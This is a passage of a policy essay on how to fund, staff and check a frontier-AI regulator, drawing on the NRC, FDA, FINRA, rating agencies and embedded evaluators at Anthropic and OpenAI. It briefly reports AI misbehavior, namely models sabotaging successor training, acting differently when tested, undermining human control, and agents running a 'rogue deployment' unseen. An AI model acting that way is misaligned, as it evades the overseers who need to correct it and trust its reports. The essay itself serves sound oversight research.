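In August 2025, technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. This is good evidence of intent to influence legislators, though it does not show that any of them changed a vote.

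### Industry fees at the NRC and the FDA

The nuclear and drug regulators both fund most of their oversight of companies with fees from those companies. Fees covered roughly 85 percent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2025. Congress sets the total, and the commission divides it among the companies each year through a public rulemaking. A power reactor's owner pays more than $5 million a year, and applicants also pay by the hour, at a standard rate above $300. Companies can comment on the fee schedule but do not bargain with the commission over what they get in return.

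Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which commits to review times in return. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. Every five years, FDA officials negotiate new performance goals with the industry's trade associations, consult patients and other groups, and send the package to Congress. Legislators rarely change much, because a lapse would force the agency to lay off reviewers. The current agreement expires in September 2027.

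The bargain solved the problem of slow reviews, which typically took around two years before 1992 and had drawn protests from patients with AIDS and cancer. But it gave the industry influence over how the agency used its time. Until 2002 the fees could pay for reviewing applications but not for monitoring drugs already on sale, which is how officials find the side effects that trials miss.

When an AI agency is funded by fees, as New York's office will be, the companies have little to bargain with if a legislature sets the fee and the agency sets its own priorities. But if the companies negotiate deadlines in exchange for renewing the budget, they can press for faster reviews at each renewal.

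### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of the FDA's deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They found that after the fee law took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

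The late approvals had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Their manufacturers had 3.3 times the odds of discontinuing at least one dosage form. The withdrawal estimate was very imprecise because there were few withdrawals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that some drugs were misclassified in the data and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the errors and revised their results, but maintained that the pattern held. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of coauthors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, using a larger dataset.

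Difficult applications also take longer, so some of these drugs may have been riskier to begin with. The link between deadlines and mistakes is plausible but unproven. If it exists, it would matter more in AI, where proposals give reviewers around 30 days instead of ten months. A statute could reduce the pressure by letting reviewers extend the deadline once if they publish a reason, and by not tying the agency's funding to the share of deadlines it meets.

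### When companies choose their judge

Credit-rating agencies had a more direct conflict of interest. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. A company that disliked one agency's grade could hire another instead.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares two rating agencies that switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. The study covers 797 corporate bonds that both agencies rated between 1971 and 1978. Before Standard & Poor's switched, Moody's gave higher grades. Afterward, Standard & Poor's grades rose to match, mainly for bonds where it could expect larger fees or where the borrower was weaker.

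The conflict of interest did much more harm when banks began packaging home loans into securities. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those securities.

Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The comparison is strongest where a developer can choose who tests its model. It is weaker for a compulsory fee, because a utility that dislikes an NRC inspection can't hire a different nuclear regulator.

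Compulsory fees can still make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees if a few of them pay most of the total. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that oversaw savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. Lenders could also change regulators by changing their charter type, as Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did in 2007 when it moved to the thrift office. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. An AI agency that collected fees from six companies would be even more exposed to losing one, so it would need a reserve or a guaranteed minimum from Congress.

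### Hiring people who understand the models

Thomas uses a benchmark of about $1 million a year in total compensation for frontier AI engineers. Most federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At Thomas's benchmark, that would pay ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. CAISI probably has dozens of staff, since civil servants cost much less. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, gets about £66 million a year.

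In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI a statutory basis and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Authorization only sets a ceiling, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

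A small budget makes an agency more dependent on the companies. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised government testers staff and computing power. This help probably improved the tests, but it also meant that the company was helping to supply the people and machines that would examine its own models.

Thomas argues that Congress won't pay civil servants $1 million or exempt an agency from ordinary hiring rules, and that a private body could avoid both limits. Thomas is right about the $1 million but overstates the rest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a public agency funded by bank fees, and it sets its own pay scale above the normal federal one. Congress could let an AI agency do the same. The agency would still pay less than the developers, but some people will take a pay cut for interesting work and early access to every leading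 model.

Secondments are another way to get current knowledge. Thomas would let companies lend engineers to the committees that draft technical rules, while permanent employees run the tests and investigations. This division is sensible because an engineer on loan can explain how a safeguard works without deciding whether a former team's model passes.

The evidence is mixed on whether officials who leave for industry favor their future employers while in office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. A future employer may value a record of toughness or skill more than past favors. Similarly, a tester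 who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model might become more attractive to developers.

Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company on specific matters they handled personally, and former senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. Neither rule stops a former tester from advising a developer behind the scenes. A longer ban on working for developers would help, but it would also discourage good applicants because their skills go out of date quickly. Congress could offset this by paying former staff during the ban.

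Officials cannot work on matters that affect their own finances, and a recruit from a developer may own shares in it worth more than a whole career's federal salary. Those shares can be difficult to sell while the company is privately held. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering public offerings in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Once a company is listed, the agency can require new staff to sell their shares.

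### The self-regulatory proposals of 2026

The idea of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) became popular in 2026, partly because of frustration with government pay and procedure. Thomas proposed one in April. Google proposed a similar body, which it called a FARO, in June, and Demis Hassabis published a personal version on July 14. Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts, industry funding, and help from government agencies and national laboratories in designing the tests. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to go through it to deploy a model in the United States.

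The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan, as did some conservatives who distrust both regulators and SROs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier, but argues that the model may suit AI because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for a new body, and the plan reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in July. According to Claims Journal, the body would report to the SEC, and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help AI companies set the standards. The plan left unclear how the body would be funded and what tests it would require. In September, Gadinis described a version in which the body would report to a Treasury official instead.

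Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order would have had limited force anyway, because a president cannot create a legal duty to join a private body. Thomas therefore considers a statute essential for compulsory membership, binding rules and an antitrust exemption. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards.

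### Thomas's blueprint

Thomas would initially require every developer that maintains a model above 10²⁶ training operations to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. A government supervisor, built from the part of CAISI that evaluates models, would update the threshold. Thomas does not want members to control the threshold, because they could use it to exclude challengers from votes or impose costs on them.

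Members would elect the industry governors, so no company would have a guaranteed seat on the board once membership had grown. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Each independent candidate would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the independent governors already serving. The supervisor could veto the result, but only the board could remove a sitting governor.

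The double majority should produce governors whom companies respect, but it also lets the industry block anyone it expects to be difficult. A safer rule would let the industry governors comment on candidates without voting on them.

To keep the self-regulatory organization's (SRO's) rules current, Thomas would let the supervisor ask it for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The SRO's examiners would inspect developers' practices from data selection to monitoring after release, and models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests. Companies would designate licensed safety officers who could take concerns directly to the board. Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinized.

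For funding, Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, within upper and lower limits set by Congress. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget. As a hypothetical example, a levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of annual spending would raise $100 million a year. The funding would still depend partly on developers, however. Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models, and a developer that builds its own data centers buys less from other companies, which would reduce the levy's revenue. The statute would therefore have to cover computing that companies supply to themselves.

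| Body | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Can the payer choose another judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Reactor owners and applicants | Congress sets the budget, the NRC the fee schedule | No |
| FDA drug review | Drug companies | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with industry | No |
| FINRA | Brokerage firms | FINRA, under SEC oversight | Rarely |
| Credit-rating agencies | Bond issuers | Private contract | Yes |
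| Thomas's AI body | Sellers of computing power | The body, with its supervisor's approval | No |

### FINRA's public majority

Thomas relies on FINRA as evidence that a majority of outsiders can restrain an industry. FINRA reserves 12 board seats for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive. Member firms elect some of the industry governors by firm size, which keeps the largest brokers from taking every industry seat.

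The public majority exists because self-regulation failed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market run by FINRA's predecessor, almost never quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that the predecessor had failed to police the market properly and that dealers had gained undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC required 14 reforms, including strong public representation.

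This history counts against Thomas's expectation that competitors will want the rules enforced against each other. Nasdaq dealers competed for customers, but they all gained from wide gaps between buying and selling prices. Frontier developers also compete, but they might all prefer an easy test or a short review.

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it return control of the board to the industry, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, and could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that its predecessor's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the original conflict, and that professional staff and independent panels now make the enforcement decisions. It also says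 the change would bring in more industry expertise.

Even the present majority has critics. Andrew Stoltmann and Benjamin Edwards, writing for a group of lawyers who represent investors, argue in *FINRA Governance Review* that the existing structure lets the securities industry exert substantial control. Burton (2017), in *Reforming FINRA*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, instead criticizes FINRA for lacking the due process and transparency people expect of a regulator. If Congress wants an AI board to have an independent majority, it should write that requirement into the statute, where neither the board nor a sympathetic supervisor can change it.

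### The constitutional limit on private rules

Congress can't simply give an industry body the power to bind companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, together with miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Under the private nondelegation doctrine that developed from such cases, a private body may propose rules or help apply them, but a government agency must make the final decision.

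Lower courts disagree about how much control the government must keep over a private regulator. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the private authority that regulates horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to rewrite them. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court was more permissive in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps run because the company only advises the government, which makes the decisions.

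An AI body that could take a model off the market immediately would probably face the same challenge as FINRA did in *Alpine*. Thomas therefore has the supervisor approve every rule and impose the most serious penalties, including suspending a model already in use.

That supervision takes time. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how Congress expanded the SEC's authority over self-regulators in 1975, after gaps had emerged in their work, and how the government then took over more and more of the decisions. The SEC can now take up to 240 days to rule on a contested FINRA proposal, which would be far too slow for frontier AI. A supervisor could approve urgent AI rules provisionally and review them afterward, but the less it checks in advance, the weaker the body's constitutional position becomes.

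### Whether the public would trust an industry body

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a FINRA-style body could work but doubt that a public majority on its board is enough to protect it. They warn of "composition drift", in which public governors develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually stops putting the public first. They also expect allied governments to resist an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards, and they expect the public to distrust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores privacy and jobs.

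Under their remedy, only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the definition of a safe model, while companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a public mission, such as the research organization RAND working with a civil rights group, would do the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and model access together for several years, including access to unreleased systems, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This deals with the rating agencies' problem better than Thomas's board does, but someone would still have to find the non-industry money, and Congress has given CAISI very little.

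In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, Thomas responds to the charge of capture by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal process in which outsiders have a role. An SRO might make some of this influence more visible, but nothing in the design would stop companies from lobbying Congress and the supervisor as well.

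Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* that a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it, and fears a system that favors a few incumbents and their investors. FINRA's record supports some of this caution. A committee of its own board found in 2009 that examiners had missed repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, whose bank was a $7 billion fraud. But the SEC, a public agency, had also failed for years to act on warnings about Stanford and Bernard Madoff.

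Nuclear power is a more encouraging example of the limited role that Steele would allow. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and grade every plant. Executives hear the grades in front of their peers, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The sociologist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this worked because an accident at one plant could ruin the whole industry, and because the NRC backed the institute with its power to close a plant. Frontier developers may have a similar interest in avoiding a disaster, but there is no federal AI regulator to back their self-regulation. The institute also keeps its plant reports confidential, and people who already distrust AI companies would be unlikely to accept the same secrecy for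 AI.

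## Independent assessment of developers' work

An agency that relies on a developer's own account of its safety work will mostly learn what the developer wants it to know. Outside assessors can correct this, but they can also become dependent on the developer, which may choose them, pay them, decide what they see or edit what they publish. Even an honest report achieves little if the agency can ignore it.

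### Who chooses and pays the assessor

In most industries, companies hire their own auditors, and frontier AI has started the same way. Safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire an assessor from a licensed pool. Developers will presumably also hire their own auditors for Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028.

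Auditors paid by the developers they assess have the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies. Funding assessors through donations removes only part of the problem. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, announced about $71 million in new commitments in August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment inside the company that autumn, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. But METR could not have done the assessment without Anthropic's permission. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticize the company's redactions could affect its future access to AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Losing access would harm an assessor like METR as much as losing a fee harms a commercial auditor, and only a legal right of entry would remove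 that threat.

Job offers can also compromise assessors' independence. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet during the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work. Such cases will recur because the field is small, so a statute should require disclosure and hold assessors to the same limits on joining a developer as the agency's own staff.

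### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in western India. In 1996, the state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Audits often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

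In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurement. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these rechecks earned more.

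| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from the pool |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

Rechecks exposed false reporting under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the rechecks found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from picking better auditors.

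The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mainly because the dirtiest sites cut their water pollution. This figure is less reliable than the one on false reporting, because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for gross violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up.

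The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply in other sectors, but the conflict of interest is much the same in AI, and part of the remedy could be used there too. An agency could store a copy of each model an assessor tests and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. If each test had an independent one-in-five chance of being repeated, the second team would have an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of ten tests with falsified results (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

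Rechecking works less well against honest mistakes, because two teams can run the same AI test, get the same score and both be wrong about how dangerous the model is. This is less of a problem when two laboratories sample the same chimney, since everyone agrees on what they are measuring. An accuracy bonus would have the same defect as rechecking, because it would reward assessors for agreeing with the second team.

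Random assignment also needs a large pool of assessors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a few organizations can assess frontier models, and a group that specializes in biological weapons may be unable to judge whether a model deceives its developer. An agency would have to assign assessors by subject, which makes it easier for a developer to predict who will assess it.

Finally, the plants responded because the regulator could penalize them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. Better audits of AI developers might produce honest reports without changing the developers' behavior if the agency that received the reports had no power to act on them.

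The Federation of American Scientists' proposal comes closest to the Gujarat design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and collect fees from the industry. But the fee system would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The revised FRONTIER Act of November 2026 also provides for assigning evaluators, so developers would not choose their own. Tech Policy Press published a more modest plan for a pooled fund, with public criteria for who counts as an independent assessor.

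All of these plans need qualified assessors. In a report from before the current bills, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, described calls for accrediting AI auditors and a shortage of qualified staff. California moved to register AI auditors in September 2026, but accreditation would go further by testing whether they are competent. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that no independent private market exists yet, so the government should do the assessments first and gradually hand them over to private assessors it has approved. This is probably the right order, though it depends on Congress giving CAISI much more money. If legislators require audits before there are enough capable auditors, developers will hire whoever is available, even if they aren't competent.

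### What the assessor can see

Developers can most easily give assessors access to the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too little. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, points out that the behavior behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face arose long before the final version, so tests of that version could not have caught it.

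Government testers have mostly worked on models at or near release, with the developer's agreement. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In the same period, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using internal information and versions of the models with some protections removed. Both examples show what testers can achieve with good access, but neither institute could have required OpenAI to provide it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Developers of models that could pose systemic risks are to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026).

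Nuclear regulation has a much older version of the embedded evaluator. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants, normally at least two per site. They can walk through the plant without an escort, read its records and watch the operators at work. The NRC employs them and reassigns them after at most seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

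Even permanent inspectors can miss a great deal, and the warning signs they do notice help only if someone follows them up. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been on site while the damage grew. NRC headquarters had let the owner postpone a shutdown that would have revealed it sooner, and the agency's inspector general later found that the cost to the company had influenced this decision.

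### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a METR team employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

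In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, a way to resolve disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. Each assessor works within an agreed scope. Transluce's staff will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviors such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

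| Assessor | Staff and time on site | Scope | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Broad, with employee-like access | Can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Attempts by models to subvert control | Can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can redact confidential material and ask for delays |

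OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. A narrow scope has some advantages, since a team with six weeks may learn more from one question than from ten, but it is a problem that the company has to agree to the question.

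A developer can also narrow broad access after granting it. During its autumn work at Anthropic, METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. This matters to a regulator because how a developer uses its resources shows its priorities more reliably than its policy documents do. A bank can't tell a government examiner to skip part of the accounts. An AI statute should likewise list what a developer may not withhold from assessors, including unreleased models, safeguards, records of internal use, relevant documents and private interviews with staff.

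Developers can fairly object that every outsider with deep access is another person who might leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, limits the most sensitive material to the researchers directly involved and has them use code names for unreleased models. Attackers still stole a key in 2026 that METR used to access public models, and they later probed its publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency that required access would have to set security standards for assessors and check compliance.

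### Summaries and raw evidence

An assessor who sees only a company's report can judge whether its argument makes sense, but not whether the facts in it are true. Drug regulation deals with this problem better than most fields. Companies that apply for approval send the FDA data on individual patients as well as their own conclusions. The agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis, try other methods and look for patients the company left out of its analysis.

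FDA inspectors also visit some of the clinics that ran the trial and compare the submitted data with the original medical records. In 2002, they investigated an Alabama doctor who had enrolled more than 400 patients in a safety study of the antibiotic Ketek. The doctor had invented patients' data and later went to prison. Reanalysis alone might not have exposed this, since fabricated numbers can look normal. But inspections are rare. The health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had visited about 1 percent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

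For a frontier model, the raw evidence would be the test questions, full transcripts of what the model did, failed runs, and records of how the developer chose which results to report. Assessors do not routinely get all of this. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. That is more than most outsiders get, but much of it is the company's own account.

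Even so, reading private material can change an assessment. Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that figure overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was technically defensible, but a reader would probably have assumed a smaller speedup.

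Assessors will often be unable to examine everything, so readers need to know how thorough each assessment was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. No one has yet shown that the highest level is achievable. A legislature could require a lower level from most developers and a higher one from those with the most capable models. The scale would also stop a company from presenting two weeks of testing as a full inspection.

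### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows the conflict of interest that can arise when a regulator delegates much of its checking to the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to examine every component. These employees represent the government, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

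Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful than it had first told the FAA, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. A faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

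U.S. House investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, banned interference with those employees, and limited what the agency could delegate on new safety-critical features.

Delegation was not the only cause, and the same system had approved many safe aircraft. But an AI agency should expect both problems that arose at Boeing. The first is pressure on insiders, which would also affect the licensed safety officers whom Thomas wants each developer to appoint under a FINRA-style body. The second is that the product changes after the regulator has reviewed it. A developer may add tools to a model or loosen a safeguard late in testing, so it should have to report any change that could invalidate an earlier result.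 The company can keep doing routine checks if the agency handles new and dangerous questions itself, but the agency must have enough expertise to recognize those questions.

### Who may edit the report

Developers have good reasons to remove some material from an assessor's report, such as instructions for building a weapon or training methods that a rival could copy. But they could also use the power to remove material to hide embarrassing findings.

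Anthropic's agreement with METR limits this power in two ways. The company can't veto publication, a point Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR may also tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. The first big test came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

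METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what kinds of evidence were missing. It also stated its conclusion freely. But outsiders could not check the reasoning and had to trust METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal. The redactions may all have been justified, but only Anthropic and METR can judge that.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, an earlier project, had slightly different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no control over the wording. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The companies let this finding appear, which counts in favor of the voluntary system, but they might be less willing to do so if a regulator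 could suspend a model because of it.

Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. This protects readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one, but it doesn't restore what OpenAI removes. A public agency could do better by always receiving the complete report. The developer could request redactions, but the agency would decide, on stated grounds, which passages to withhold from everyone else.

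### What the agency does with the findings

Before the Gujarat experiment, the state's regulator thought the audits were so unreliable that it hardly looked at them. The industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. AI audits could also be ignored if a law requires developers to submit them but does not require officials to respond.

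The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a useful model. Congress established this outside panel of up to fifteen experts by statute in 1957. The committee reviews applications for new power reactors and gives its view in a public letter, and members who disagree can add their own comments. The NRC can reject the committee's advice, but it knows that anyone can read the letter.

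The committee is not fully independent, since the NRC appoints its members. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. The committee survived because it was established by statute, which is a good reason to establish an AI panel the same way.

Advisers also need to be told about problems with the evidence they review. In January 2003 the FDA asked its outside experts to discuss Ketek without telling them that inspectors had found serious problems in the main safety study. The agency approved the drug in 2004, relying partly on reports from other countries, and withdrew two of its three approved uses in 2007 after cases of severe liver damage.

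Anthropic's most recent risk report shows why an obligation to respond would matter for AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No official had to resolve that disagreement. A statute could require the agency to accept or reject each major finding within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and to order any repair it thought necessary. If the assessor and the developer disagreed about a serious risk, the agency could send in a second assessor.

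### The limits of the tests

Even an independent assessor has to work with the tests that exist. One problem is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum on a test that it can no longer distinguish between them. If one model gets 97 percent and its successor gets 99, the second could be slightly better or vastly better. METR noted in November that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Earlier, the LessWrong user wunan pointed out that all the tests of AI research ability in an Anthropic model report were nearly saturated.

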